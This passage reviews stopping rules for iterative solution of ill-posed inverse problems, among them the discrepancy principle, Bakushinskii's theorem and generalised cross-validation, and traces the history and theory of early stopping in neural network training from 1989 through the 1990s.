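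They tested the rule on a motion-blurred photograph, a blurred galaxy and a tomographic scan, with 1,000 noise samples for each. In all three problems, the steps at which it stopped were centred on the best step. Two established rules aimed at prediction error were systematically off the best step, though their stopping steps varied less, and they gave slightly worse reconstructions. The new rule still requires knowing the noise variance.

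### Bakushinskii's theorem

Users often do not know the noise level $\delta$, and many stopping rules do not use it. In 1984, A. B. Bakushinskii proved that no such rule can converge in the worst case if the problem is ill-posed. Convergence in the worst case means that the largest error over all data within $\delta$ of the exact data tends to zero as $\delta$ does.

Tomba gives a short proof. Suppose that a rule uses only the data and converges in this sense. The rule has to handle exact data too, and for those it must return the exact solution. Now take a sequence of exact data sets $y_1, y_2, \dots$ that approach $y$. Each $y_n$ also counts as a noisy version of $y$, so the solutions returned for $y_n$ must approach the solution for $y$. Since those are the exact solutions for $y_n$, the exact solution depends continuously on the data, which contradicts the assumption that the problem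 is ill-posed.

Differentiation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a measurement of a smooth curve contains a ripple of $0.001\sin(5000t)$. A real ripple changes the slope by up to 5 in either direction, whereas noise leaves the true slope unchanged. We cannot tell from the measured curve alone which it is, because the exact data could be the curve with or without the ripple. If we knew that the instrument was accurate to 0.0001, we could conclude that the ripple was real, since it would be too large to be noise.

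The theorem concerns the limit as the noise goes to zero and does not bound how well a rule performs at a fixed noise level. It also does not apply to problems that are merely ill-conditioned, such as the two-pixel camera.

### Wahba's use of generalised cross-validation

Meanwhile, statisticians had been choosing the number of iterations without knowing the noise level. Raskutti and colleagues cite a 1987 chapter by Grace Wahba, *Three topics in ill-posed problems*, but the method dates back to at least 1980, when Wahba applied generalised cross-validation to Landweber iteration in *Ill posed problems*, a University of Wisconsin technical report. She had in mind problems such as computerised tomography, which may involve many thousands of readings. She describes the number of iterations as a regularisation parameter and calls this a "(known) result", citing Miller (1974), Strand (1976),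 Fleming (1977) and Björck and Eldén (1979).

Ordinary cross-validation, in its leave-one-out form, predicts each reading from all the others. For many linear methods there is a shortcut: the prediction error for a reading equals its ordinary residual divided by $1 - a$, where $a$ is the weight of that reading in its own fitted value. Generalised cross-validation replaces the individual weights by their average. For Landweber iteration with $n$ readings, this gives

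$$V(k) = \frac{n\,\|y^\delta - Ax_k\|^2}{\left(n - \sum_i f_i\right)^2}.$$

The numerator falls as the fit improves. The denominator also falls, because the sum of the filter factors, which is in effect the number of components fitted, grows with each iteration. The user computes $V(1), V(2), \dots$ until a minimum appears, and does not need the noise variance to do so.

In the three-component example, the expected value of $V(k)$ is lowest at step 158, where the expected squared error is 1.18, practically the best attainable. But the method is meant for large data sets, and with only three readings the minimum of $V(k)$ in a single experiment could fall almost anywhere.

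Wahba's criterion is meant to minimise the error in the predicted readings, $A(x_k - x)$, rather than the error in the solution. Wahba acknowledged that minimising the solution error might be more desirable, but pointed out that estimating its minimum is itself an ill-posed problem. In her experiments with synthetic data, mostly on regularisation with a penalty, the minima of the two errors tended to lie close together, though they need not always do so. *Asymptotic optimality of generalized cross-validation for choosing the regularization parameter* proves that the method's choice of penalty weight is asymptotically optimal for prediction whatever the error variance, but suboptimal for the solution when the solution is too smooth relative to the penalty.

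In *A formal comparison of methods proposed for the numerical solution*, Anderssen and Prenter (1981) compared several ways of solving integral equations of the first kind, citing Strand's 1974 paper and Wahba's report. They proved that for convolution equations, which describe a uniform blur, Tikhonov regularisation and Strand's version of Landweber iteration are both Wiener filters. A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency component by $1/(1 + q)$, where $q$ is the ratio of noise power to signal power in the data at that frequency.

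On this view, choosing a stopping step amounts to assuming a value of $q$ for every direction. At step 175 in the three-component example, the filter factors correspond to ratios of 0.21 in the 0.1 direction and 57 in the 0.01 direction, while the actual ratios are 0.25 and 25. No single step can match both ratios, so the best step is a compromise.

### Why both results can be right

Bakushinskii and Wahba made different assumptions about the noise. In Bakushinskii's theorem, the noise may be any disturbance smaller than $\delta$, including a smooth ripple that looks exactly like signal. In Wahba's model, the errors in the readings are independent, with mean zero and the same variance. Such errors spread over all directions and almost never form a smooth ripple. In many of those directions the signal contributes almost nothing to the data, so the data there show the noise level and the user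 does not have to supply it.

Wahba's method is also meant only to perform well on average as the number of readings grows. It can do so despite occasional bad results, whereas a single persistent bad case rules out worst-case convergence. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto (2010)* later confirmed this distinction by disproving the common assumption that the theorem carries over to random noise in general. Independence still matters, because generalised cross-validation can also treat neighbouring errors as signal if they are strongly correlated.

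Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) replied in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* with an approach that keeps the discrepancy principle. They assumed that the user can repeat the whole measurement $n$ times while the unknown stays the same. The user averages the measurements, estimates the noise in the average from their scatter (the sample standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$), and applies the discrepancy principle with this estimate as $\delta$. The measurements must be independent and unbiased with finite variance, but can otherwise have any distribution. As $n$ grows, the reconstruction converges to the true solution in probability, at essentially the best worst-case rate. Landweber iteration is one of the methods covered. Repeated measurement is common practice, and Harrach and colleagues mention that the first image of a black hole involved averages of up to a billion samples.

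Convergence in probability does not limit the error in very rare cases, and here that error can be huge. Harrach and colleagues constructed an example with singular values 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, a true solution of zero, and an assumed noise level of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a probability of at least $10^{-n}$, all $n$ measurements err in the same direction by at least one standard deviation. The assumed noise level is then much too low, and the rule includes directions with tiny singular values. The resulting errors are large enough to make the mean squared error at least $10^n/(n(n-1))$, which exceeds 100 million for ten measurements. The 9 per cent of cases in the three-component example are a milder version of this failure.

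Their remedy is an "emergency stop" that forbids regularisation parameters below $1/n$. For Landweber iteration, this sets a limit of roughly $n$ steps. With this stop and a mild extra condition on the noise, the mean squared error also converges to zero. This is consistent with Bakushinskii's theorem, because repeated measurements supply the information that the theorem shows to be necessary.

The discrepancy principle is still used for random noise. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016) compared stopping based on the residual with stopping at the best possible step in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*. The Python package described in *EarlyStopping (2025)* includes Landweber iteration with discrepancy stopping.

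### Nonlinear problems

Many instruments respond nonlinearly to the unknown, so that the equation is $F(x) = y$ and no single matrix describes it. The natural extension of Landweber iteration replaces $A$ at each step by the derivative of $F$ at the current estimate:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + F'(x_k)^{*}\left(y^\delta - F(x_k)\right).$$

Singular directions now change from step to step, and the filter-factor analysis breaks down. The argument about falling error survives in part. Hanke, Neubauer and Scherzer (1995), in *A convergence analysis of the Landweber iteration for nonlinear ill-posed problems*, proved that suitable stopping makes the iteration stable, with an error of order $\delta^{1/2}$ under further conditions. The main assumption is that, near the solution, replacing $F$ by its linear approximation causes an error of at most a fraction $\eta$ of the actual change in $F$:

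$$\|F(\tilde{x}) - F(x) - F'(x)(\tilde{x} - x)\| \le \eta\,\|F(\tilde{x}) - F(x)\|, \qquad \eta < \tfrac12.$$

The starting guess must also be close enough to a solution. Kaltenbacher, in *Methods for Inverse Problems*, gives the corresponding safety factor in the discrepancy principle as $2(1+\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. This is 2.75 for $\eta = 0.1$ and 14 for $\eta = 0.4$, so in a strongly nonlinear problem the user must stop while the misfit is still many times larger than the noise. Hanke later applied the refinement from the linear case and reduced the factor for $\eta = 0.1$ to about 1.4. His factor approaches 1 as the problem becomes closer to linear. The smaller factor allows more iterations, which make the estimate more accurate.

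### Faster iterations

Landweber iteration is slow. Its number of steps grows as $\delta^{-2/(2\mu+1)}$, and this rate cannot be improved in general. Accelerated versions halve the exponent, so 10,000 steps become roughly 100. Many users prefer the method of conjugate gradients, which Hestenes and Stiefel introduced in 1952 for solving systems of linear equations. Its $k$-th estimate is the weighted sum of the $k$ products $A^{*}y^\delta, (A^{*}A)A^{*}y^\delta, \dots, (A^{*}A)^{k-1}A^{*}y^\delta$ that fits the data best. Because the weights depend on the data, rather than being fixed in advance as in Landweber iteration, the filter factors also depend on the noise, which makes the method harder to analyse.

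Conjugate gradients converges faster, but it also brings in the noise sooner. In exact arithmetic, it finishes after at most as many steps as there are distinct singular values. In the three-component example it reaches full inversion, with an expected squared error of 25.3, after three steps, so a user can stop early only at step 1 or step 2. Landweber iteration needs tens of thousands of steps to reach a comparable error, and hundreds of its steps are nearly as good as the best one.

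Realistic problems allow more error in the choice of stopping step, but still not much. In the simulations of *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems (2024)*, the best steps for reconstructing the signals all came before step 20, and a residual-based rule tended to stop slightly too soon. For one signal, the rule typically stopped between steps 11 and 12 instead of between 12 and 13, and the error was about 6 per cent above the minimum. For another, it stopped near step 7 instead of step 12, and the error was more than twice the minimum.

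Another remedy is to make the exact stopping step matter less. Nagy and O'Leary describe hybrid methods, which run a fast iteration of this type but apply Tikhonov regularisation to the small problem that arises at each step. They choose the penalty weight by weighted generalised cross-validation. The penalty controls the noise, so extra iterations do much less harm.

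## The first neural networks stopped on held-out data, 1989 to 1993

The discrepancy principle needs the noise level, and Wahba's method needs the filter factors of a linear operator. Someone training a neural network in the late 1980s usually had neither, because the network's outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights and nobody could say in advance how noisy a set of labelled speech recordings was. But they could easily set some recordings aside and check how the network did on them during training.

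Most of these networks passed their inputs through a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and maps it into a limited range, and the outputs combine the results. Adding hidden units adds weights. Researchers usually trained the networks by gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the gradient efficiently.

### A speech recogniser with more weights than examples

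At the 1989 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, asked how many weights a network can have before its performance on new data suffers. The engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb was ten training examples per weight. In speech recognition, which Morgan and Bourlard were working on, this would have ruled out almost any useful network.

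Morgan and Bourlard trained their network on 100 German sentences from one speaker, which gave 26,767 patterns, and held out another 100 sentences from the same speaker, which gave 26,702. The network classified each short slice of speech as one of 50 phonemes (speech sounds). It received nine neighbouring slices at once, each coded as one of 132 standard sounds, so it had 1,188 inputs. Widrow's rule would have allowed about two hidden units, but they tried 5, 20, 50 and 200.

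After every pass through the training set, Morgan and Bourlard measured the classification rate on the held-out sentences. If it was falling, they reduced the learning rate. They stopped training when further passes no longer improved the classification rate. They report percentages of correct answers, which correspond to the following error rates.

| Hidden units | Weights per training pattern | Training error | Held-out error |
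|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 37.2% | 45.8% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 24.3% | 37.3% |
| 50 | 2.31 | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| 200 | 9.3 | 13.3% | 40.4% |

The best network had 20 hidden units, but a network with ten times as many weights had a held-out error only 3.1 percentage points higher. The 50-unit network fit its training data slightly worse than the 20-unit one despite being more flexible, perhaps because its training stopped sooner. Two classical statistical classifiers did worse, with held-out errors of 55.2% and 47.0%, but they were given only one slice of speech at a time because with nine they would have had far too many parameters to estimate.

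Morgan and Bourlard used the held-out sentences to control the training, so what they called the test set would now be called a validation set. The held-out errors in the table may therefore be slightly too low. In another experiment, they divided the data into three parts and kept the third entirely out of the training procedure. They found no significant difference between the classification rates on the two held-out parts. The training procedure based only a few decisions on a large number of held-out patterns, so chance could have had little effect on the results.

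The speech results do not show how much stopping helped, because Morgan and Bourlard give no figures for the same networks trained without it. They used a second, artificial experiment to examine that.

### What happened without stopping

In the artificial task, the network had to sort points with four coordinates into 16 arbitrary classes. There were only 64 points, four per class. Morgan and Bourlard added random noise to them twice, once to make a training set and once to make a test set. They then trained networks with 4 to 128 hidden units for 10,000 passes and measured the test error along the way.

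In the version with less noise, the 128-unit network's training error fell from 52.8% after 5,000 passes to 8.9% after 10,000, while its test error rose from 59.5% to 71.9%. Guessing would give an error of about 94%. Test error rose between these two points at all six network sizes, but by only 1.2 percentage points for the network with eight hidden units. When Morgan and Bourlard doubled the noise, most of the networks did best at around 2,000 passes instead of 5,000. The best step for the two-pixel camera also comes earlier when the readings are noisier.

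The small differences in this experiment are less certain than they look. Morgan and Bourlard averaged ten successive scores and estimated the standard deviation of the average at roughly 1%. A single score on 64 points has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so their estimate assumes that the ten scores were nearly independent. But the scores came from the same test points and from successive states of the same network, so the real uncertainty was probably larger.

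Chauvin's *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, from the same conference, reported a similar effect on real speech. Chauvin trained a network on 63 patterns to distinguish nine phonemes. Between 500 and 10,000 passes, the error on 27 held-out patterns rose from about 7% to 26% with five hidden units, and from about 5% to 38% with ten. Chauvin saw the same curve as Morgan and Bourlard, but to remedy overtraining he proposed simplifying the network rather than stopping training. When he added penalties on the weights and on the activity of the hidden units, the error stayed at about 5% however long he trained.

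### Held-out data as a guide to weight elimination

Andreas Weigend, Bernardo Huberman and David Rumelhart worked on forecasting, where records are often short and noisy. Their first example was the yearly number of sunspots, a standard forecasting test. In the abstract of *Predicting the Future* (1990), they list "the statistical method of validation" and a complexity penalty they called weight elimination as separate measures against overfitting.

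In their next paper, validation has a smaller role. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, add the following penalty to the squared training error:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{w_i^2/w_0^2}{1 + w_i^2/w_0^2}.$$

Each weight $w_i$ much larger than the scale $w_0$ adds nearly $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the total for large weights is roughly proportional to their number. For weights much smaller than $w_0$, the penalty behaves like ordinary weight decay. On the sunspot series, the penalty left only three hidden units. The network's error on years outside the training data was half that of the benchmark, a statistical model by Howell Tong.

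Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. If it is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, it drives all the weights to zero. Weigend and colleagues start with $\lambda = 0$ and adjust it after every pass. They raise it slightly if the training error is still falling or is already below a target. If the error is above the target and rising, they lower $\lambda$.

The user can set the target by watching the error on held-out examples during training and noting the training error at which overfitting sets in. Weigend and colleagues mention that the target could also come from an estimate of the noise in the training data. A target set from a noise estimate works much like the threshold in the discrepancy principle, which they do not mention.

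In their second example, a network used exchange rates up to a Monday to predict the next day's change in the German mark against the dollar. After about 230 passes, it reached the target training error set by cross-validation. Training continued, but the penalty then grew and removed weights while the training error stayed roughly constant. The paper therefore used held-out data to detect overfitting and relied on the penalty to correct it.

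The forecasts explained 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the variance in two test periods, a small but real signal in such noisy data. Networks without precautions failed on new data almost from the start of training. The paper describes one training period and two test periods but no separate validation period, so the results are somewhat too favourable if the cross-validation used the test periods.

### Stopping compared with penalties and pruning

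By the early 1990s, three common ways to keep an oversized network from overfitting were penalties, early stopping and pruning, which removes weights that seem to matter little. Hergert, Finnoff and Zimmermann, at Siemens in Munich, compared the three using simulations in *A comparison of weight elimination methods for reducing complexity in neural networks* (1992). They found that all three could improve generalisation considerably, but that how well each worked depended on the task.

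A year later, Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann ran a larger comparison in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, using data they generated from 16 artificial sources, five without noise and eleven with it. Some sources were sums or products of simple functions, some were sums of bell-shaped bumps, and some were the outputs of a large random network. Several included inputs that had no influence on the output. For each source, they drew six data sets with 200 to 1,400 training examples, 100 to 600 validation examples and 1,000 examples for measuring the final error.

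Finnoff and colleagues started each method for preventing overfitting from a network with ten hidden units. They used two versions of stopped training, one with a constant learning rate and one that reduced the rate once overtraining appeared. They tested weight decay and Weigend's penalty both at constant strength and in a delayed form that switched the penalty on only after the validation error began to rise. They also tested several kinds of pruning. As benchmarks, they trained networks with three, six and ten hidden units to convergence.

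For each source, they ranked the methods and gave the same rank to those that did not differ significantly. The table shows the average ranks of some methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, delayed | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Pruning by a statistical test | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Stopped training, learning rate reduced | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Stopped training, constant learning rate | 3.8 | 3.5 |
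| Weight decay, constant | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Weigend's penalty, constant | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| No precautions, ten hidden units | 5.2 | 5.2 |

This work became the standard evidence that early stopping beats explicit penalties. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, cites the group's 1993 work to support the claim that early stopping has proved superior to regularisation "in many cases".

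In the ranking, stopped training did better on average than penalties that were constant from the start, but worse than the same penalties when they were delayed. The validation set also determined when to switch on the delayed penalties, so the best results came from combining validation with a penalty.

The advantage over constant penalties is also much larger without noise than with it. In the noise-free tasks, both constant penalties ranked below the ten-unit network with no precautions, although Finnoff and colleagues write that every method improved on training to convergence. This is probably because a constant penalty always introduces some bias, and without noise there is less variance for it to remove. With noise, the more realistic case, plain stopping was only slightly ahead of constant weight decay, with an average rank of 3.5 against 3.7. Average ranks also don't show how large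 the differences in error were.

Tuning may account for part of the gap. Early stopping uses the validation set to choose a new stopping point for every data set, whereas a constant penalty keeps its strength unless the user adjusts it. Finnoff and colleagues tried several settings for the penalties but otherwise kept parameter values fixed. In linear problems, stopping after $k$ steps and a penalty of weight $1/(\omega k)$ have similar filter factors, so a large gap between the two methods would be surprising if both were well tuned.

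Finnoff and colleagues also noticed that the networks overfitted even when the data contained no noise, which contradicted the common view that overfitting means fitting noise. With a few hundred examples and several decoy inputs, a network can learn patterns that exist only because of which examples happened to be in the training set. The discrepancy principle would not prevent this, because with a noise level of zero it would let training run until the fit was perfect. Held-out examples reveal the problem because they contain different input values.

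### Who was first

Prechelt credits early stopping to Morgan and Bourlard. A few years earlier, Dodier wrote in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* that the first references "include" Morgan and Bourlard's paper and the 1990 article by Weigend, Huberman and Rumelhart, so there may be others.

Of these two, Morgan and Bourlard have the better claim. They presented their work in 1989 and describe training that actually stopped when held-out performance no longer improved. Chauvin cites a talk they gave under the same title at a meeting in Snowbird, Utah, also in 1989. They do not claim to have invented the method. They say they came to see the need for it during their speech research, and they point out that cross-validation had already proved useful for choosing the size of time-series models.

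Others may have used held-out data to decide when to stop training earlier, but not published it or published it somewhere less visible. Robert Hecht-Nielsen is one candidate. Amari and colleagues cite a 1989 work of his, but in a sentence that covers both stopping and regularisers, so the citation alone does not show which he recommended. Morgan and Bourlard's paper is therefore best described as the earliest well-documented case.

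The credit also applies only to neural networks. By 1980 Wahba had already used generalised cross-validation to choose among the successive iterates of Landweber's method. Finnoff and colleagues later called stopped training "a true innovation" of neural network research, arguing that it treats every set of weights reached during training as a candidate model, whereas classical methods consider only the end points. Using a separate set of examples to decide when to stop training a nonlinear network was new around 1989.

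### A curve watched by eye

By the mid-1990s the procedure had a standard outline. In Dodier's description, the user starts with weights close to zero and stops training if the validation error increases over time. The outline includes no minimum size or duration for that increase.

If the validation errors at six successive checks are 0.30, 0.26, 0.27, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, someone who stops at the first increase keeps the weights with an error of 0.26. Waiting for two increases in a row takes twice as much training but yields weights with an error of 0.24.

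Researchers decided when to stop in different ways. When held-out performance declined, Morgan and Bourlard lowered the learning rate before they stopped training. Finnoff and colleagues waited for a "repeated increase" in held-out error but did not specify how many increases that meant. They designed their pruning programs to imitate what experienced users did by hand. Prechelt, who later compared fourteen formal criteria, reports that people either watched the training and judged for themselves when to stop it, or chose an automatic criterion ad hoc.

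Reed and Marks (1999) warn in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that validation curves are often noisy, can have several local minima, and sometimes stay flat for a long time before a steep drop. They recommend training until the network is clearly overfitting and then going back to the best weights. This avoids stopping at the first small rise in the curve, but it saves less computing time, and the user still has to judge when the network is clearly overfitting.

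## Mathematical analyses of stopped training in the 1990s

People who judged validation curves by eye had no theory of what shape the curves should have. The first analyses to provide one dealt with linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of the inputs or of fixed functions of them. Gradient descent on the squared error of such a network is Landweber iteration, so its behaviour can be worked out step by step.

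### Several minima in one validation curve

In *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, Chauvin (1990) calculated how the validation error of a simple linear network changes during training. The error depended strongly on the initial weights and could "weave" up and down if training went on long enough. Chauvin then observed this weaving in both linear and nonlinear networks on a speech task.

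A year later, Baldi and Chauvin, in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, treated networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. Such a network can be followed one mode at a time, where a mode is a direction in which the inputs vary independently of the other directions. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along mode $i$, the network's weight for that mode moves from its initial value $a_i(0)$ towards its final value $a_i(\infty)$ according to

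$$a_i(k) = a_i(\infty) + (1 - \omega\lambda_i)^k\left[a_i(0) - a_i(\infty)\right].$$

This is the filter-factor formula again, with $\lambda_i$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$ and an arbitrary starting point. When the steps are small, a mode with a hundred times the variance of another converges about a hundred times faster.

If the validation inputs vary along the same directions as the training inputs, the validation error is a constant plus one term per mode. Each term is proportional to $(a_i - b_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the current weight and $b_i$ is the weight that best fits the validation examples. This weight usually differs from the final trained weight $a_i(\infty)$ because the training and validation sets contain different examples and different noise. If $b_i$ lies between the initial and final weights, the term falls until $a_i$ reaches $b_i$ and then rises.

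Suppose that two modes contribute equally to the validation error, that both weights start at 0 and end at 1, and that the best value of each for the validation set is 0.8. One mode learns a thousand times faster than the other. The validation error starts at 1.28 and falls to 0.637 as the fast weight passes 0.8. It then rises to 0.670 as that weight approaches 1, while the slow weight has hardly moved. After about a thousand times as many steps, the slow weight reaches 0.8 and the error falls to 0.04, before rising to its final value of 0.08. Stopping at the first rise would therefore leave an error about sixteen times the minimum.

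With $n$ modes there can be up to $n$ local minima of different depths, as well as long plateaus. Baldi and Chauvin found that under certain simple assumptions, small initial weights guarantee a single minimum. Small initial weights are not enough without those assumptions, since both weights in the example start at zero. A validation curve with several dips therefore does not necessarily indicate nonlinearity or too few validation examples.

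### A stopping point without a validation set

Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning* (1994), looked for the step that is best on average over the noise. They kept the hidden units of a network fixed and trained only the $d$ weights leading to the output. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $s^2$, the expected error on new examples after $k$ steps exceeds the lowest possible error by about

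$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i\delta_i^2(1 - \omega\lambda_i)^{2k} \;+\; \frac{s^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[1 - (1 - \omega\lambda_i)^k\right]^2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the initial error of the weight in direction $i$. Wang and colleagues call the first sum the approximation error and the second term the complexity error. These are squared bias and variance, measured on the network's predictions and not on its weights.

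They call the sum in the complexity error, without the factor $s^2/n$, the effective size of the network. It starts at 0 and approaches $d$. In the earlier three-component Landweber example, it is about 1.7 at step 175, so the noise affects the stopped estimate's predictions about as much as if 1.7 components were fully fitted instead of three.

The best step comes when the falling approximation error and the rising complexity error are of similar size. Because the approximation error shrinks geometrically while the complexity error is of order $1/n$, the best number of steps is proportional to $\ln n$. In the two-pixel camera, averaging a hundred photographs cuts the noise by a factor of ten and moves the best step from about 160 to about 600. Another hundredfold increase in photographs adds only about 460 steps. In ill-posed problems the number of steps can grow much faster, as a power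 of $1/\delta$, because there are always directions with smaller singular values.

Wang and colleagues also showed how to choose the step without held-out data. The training error is too low as an estimate of the error on new examples because the network has fitted some of the noise in its own examples. On average, it is too low by

$$\frac{2s^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[1 - (1 - \omega\lambda_i)^k\right].$$

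The user adds this correction to the training error and picks the step with the lowest total. At convergence, every bracket equals 1 and the correction becomes $2s^2d/n$, as in Akaike's information criterion, a standard rule for choosing the number of parameters in a model.

In the three-component example, the expected total is lowest at step 160, close to the 158 given by Wahba's generalised cross-validation. Both methods use the sum of the filter factors, but the criterion of Wang and colleagues also needs the noise variance. Wang and colleagues write that their results provide "for the first time a precise language to describe overtraining phenomena", although Wahba's 1980 report already contained much of that language for linear machines. They cite neither Wahba nor any other work on inverse problems.

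A sequel by Wang and Venkatesh, *Temporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, extended the decomposition to nonlinear networks whose weights are already close to the best ones. Their formula replaces $s^2$ with a separate quantity for each direction, which depends on how much the gradient at the best weights varies from example to example. This quantity can be positive even without noise in the data if the network cannot represent the target exactly. The complexity error then grows during training just as it does with noisy data, which may explain some of the overfitting that Finnoff and colleagues saw in their noise-free tasks. Wang and Venkatesh acknowledge that their results contain parameters that are typically unknown, so a user cannot apply the results directly.

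### Where the stopped weights lie

An average says little about what a particular validation set will do. Dodier examined this for linear networks and very small steps. Let $E_t$ be the training error and $E_v$ the validation error. The weights move in the direction $-\nabla E_t$, so the validation error changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE_v}{dt} = -\nabla E_v \cdot \nabla E_t.$$

The validation error stops falling when its gradient is at right angles to the gradient of the training error. In a linear network, the weights where this happens form a quadratic surface, usually an ellipsoid, that passes through the best fit to the training set and the best fit to the validation set. If the inputs in both sets are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the surface is a sphere, and the line between the two best fits is a diameter.

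Dodier also estimated the probability that training stops at each point along its path. The most probable stopping point is approximately the one that unlimited validation data would give, regardless of the size of the validation set. With a small set, the actual stopping points are scattered around it.

Results can vary widely between validation sets. In a simulation, Dodier kept one training set of 20 examples fixed and drew 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each. Training stopped partway with 701 of them. With 288, the validation error rose from the start, so early stopping would have returned the initial weights and the network would have learned nothing. With the remaining 11, the error never rose.

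Dodier was cautious about extending such results to nonlinear networks. Large-sample theory describes only the neighbourhood of the final weights, but the stopping point depends on where training starts and on the whole path it takes. He warned that local minima and other nonlinear effects might invalidate Wang and Venkatesh's extension.

### What perfect timing gains with many examples

Amari and colleagues asked how much early stopping could help if the best stopping time were known. They assumed that the examples come from a "teacher" network with the same architecture as the network being trained, so a true set of weights exists. They also assumed that the number of examples $n$ is large compared with the number of weights $m$.

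Close to the true weights, one can measure distance so that the excess generalisation error is half the squared distance. In these units, the fully trained weights differ from the true ones in a random direction, and each of the $m$ components of the difference has variance $1/n$. The average squared distance is therefore $m/n$, and the average excess error is $m/(2n)$.

Training starts far away, relative to this distance, and approaches its end point along an almost straight line. Stopping early means ending up at an earlier point on the line, so it can correct only the component of the miss that lies along it. In half of all cases the weights overshoot in that direction, and perfect timing removes this component entirely. In the other half they fall short, so it is best not to stop at all. (The favourable and unfavourable readings of the two-pixel camera are examples of the two cases.)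 On average, perfect timing removes half of one component, which reduces the excess error to

$$\frac{m - \tfrac12}{2n}.$$

For a network with 100 weights, this is an improvement of half a per cent. In *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997) point out that the gain is even smaller with a single stopping time for all data sets, as in the analysis by Wang and colleagues.

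This is consistent with the three-component example, in which stopping prevented an error of 25, because that error came from a direction in which the noise was five times as strong as the signal. No such direction remains when the number of weights is fixed and there are enough examples.

### How many examples to hold out

In practice, users have to find the stopping point with a validation set, and the examples in it are not available for training. If the user holds out a share $h$ of the examples, Amari and colleagues calculate the average excess error as

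$$\frac{1}{4n}\left[\frac{2m-1}{1-h} + \frac{1}{h}\right].$$

It is lowest at

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{2m-1}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2m}}.$$

For 100 weights, the exact formula gives a validation share of 6.6 per cent, and the approximation gives the 7 per cent that Amari and colleagues quote. The share is small because the validation examples only locate a point on a line, while the training examples determine 100 weights. The table shows how much performance is lost at different shares, compared with training on all the examples to convergence.

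| Share held out | Increase in excess error, 100 weights |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 6.6% | 14% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 33% | 51% |
| 50% | 100% |

Even with the best split, validation-based stopping makes the result worse, because the 14 per cent lost is much larger than the half per cent that perfect timing could gain. Amari and colleagues note that Guyon and Kearns found similar square-root scaling by bounding the error of cross-validation.

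### What happens with fewer examples

The simulations used networks with eight inputs, eight hidden units and 108 adjustable weights. Amari and colleagues generated labels at random from the probabilities computed by a teacher network, and trained student networks of the same design. They compared three procedures: training to convergence on all the examples, stopping with validation sets of various sizes, and stopping at the best moment according to 50,000 additional examples. They averaged each result over 128 to 256 trials on a parallel computer.

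With more than about 30 examples per weight (roughly 3,200 in total), training to convergence worked best and the errors followed the formula closely. With fewer examples, early stopping improved generalisation substantially. The predicted validation share of 7 per cent was still a rough guide, although results with small validation sets became more variable as the number of examples fell.

Amari and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation, which they describe as not rigorous. With fewer examples, the fully trained weights tend to be further from the true ones. Once that distance is no longer tiny compared with the distance from the starting point to the true weights, training is much more likely to overshoot the true weights than to fall short of them, and the chance that stopping early helps rises from one half to nearly one. In the extreme case, the starting point is closer to the true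 weights than the fully trained weights usually are, and it can be best not to train at all.

With the best possible stopping, the simulated error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the number of examples $n$ was moderate, and as $1/n$ only when $n$ was large.

When a network has at least as many weights as training examples, it can memorise the examples, and overfitting is severe. Amari and colleagues still advise against simple validation-based stopping in this case, because splitting such a small set wastes information. They recommend penalties, or forms of cross-validation that use every example for validation in turn.

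Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, objected that the theory does not cover "the much more frequent case when training examples are scarce". Earlier experiments support his objection. Morgan and Bourlard's best speech network had about one training pattern per weight, and even their smallest had only about four. The large-sample result is correct under its assumptions, but those assumptions would rarely have held for a user in 1995. Amari and colleagues themselves say that practical data sets are often too small. Prechelt also pointed out that Wang and colleagues' analysis excludes networks with trained hidden units, and that neither theory provides a stopping criterion for the jagged validation curves of real networks.

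### Early stopping as a form of weight decay

Amari's simulations showed that stopping helps when examples are scarce. Penalties on the weights also help in this case, and for linear problems the two methods have similar filter factors. Between 1990 and 1995, researchers in image reconstruction, control engineering and neural networks separately published versions of this equivalence under different conditions.

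Fleming (1990) announced his in the title of a paper on imaging, *Equivalence of Regularization and Truncated Iteration*. For Landweber iteration, the equivalence is exact if the penalty may have a different weight $\alpha_i$ in each singular direction. Such a penalty has filter factors $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2 + \alpha_i)$, and these equal Landweber's if

$$\alpha_i = \sigma_i^2\,\frac{(1 - \omega\sigma_i^2)^k}{1 - (1 - \omega\sigma_i^2)^k}.$$

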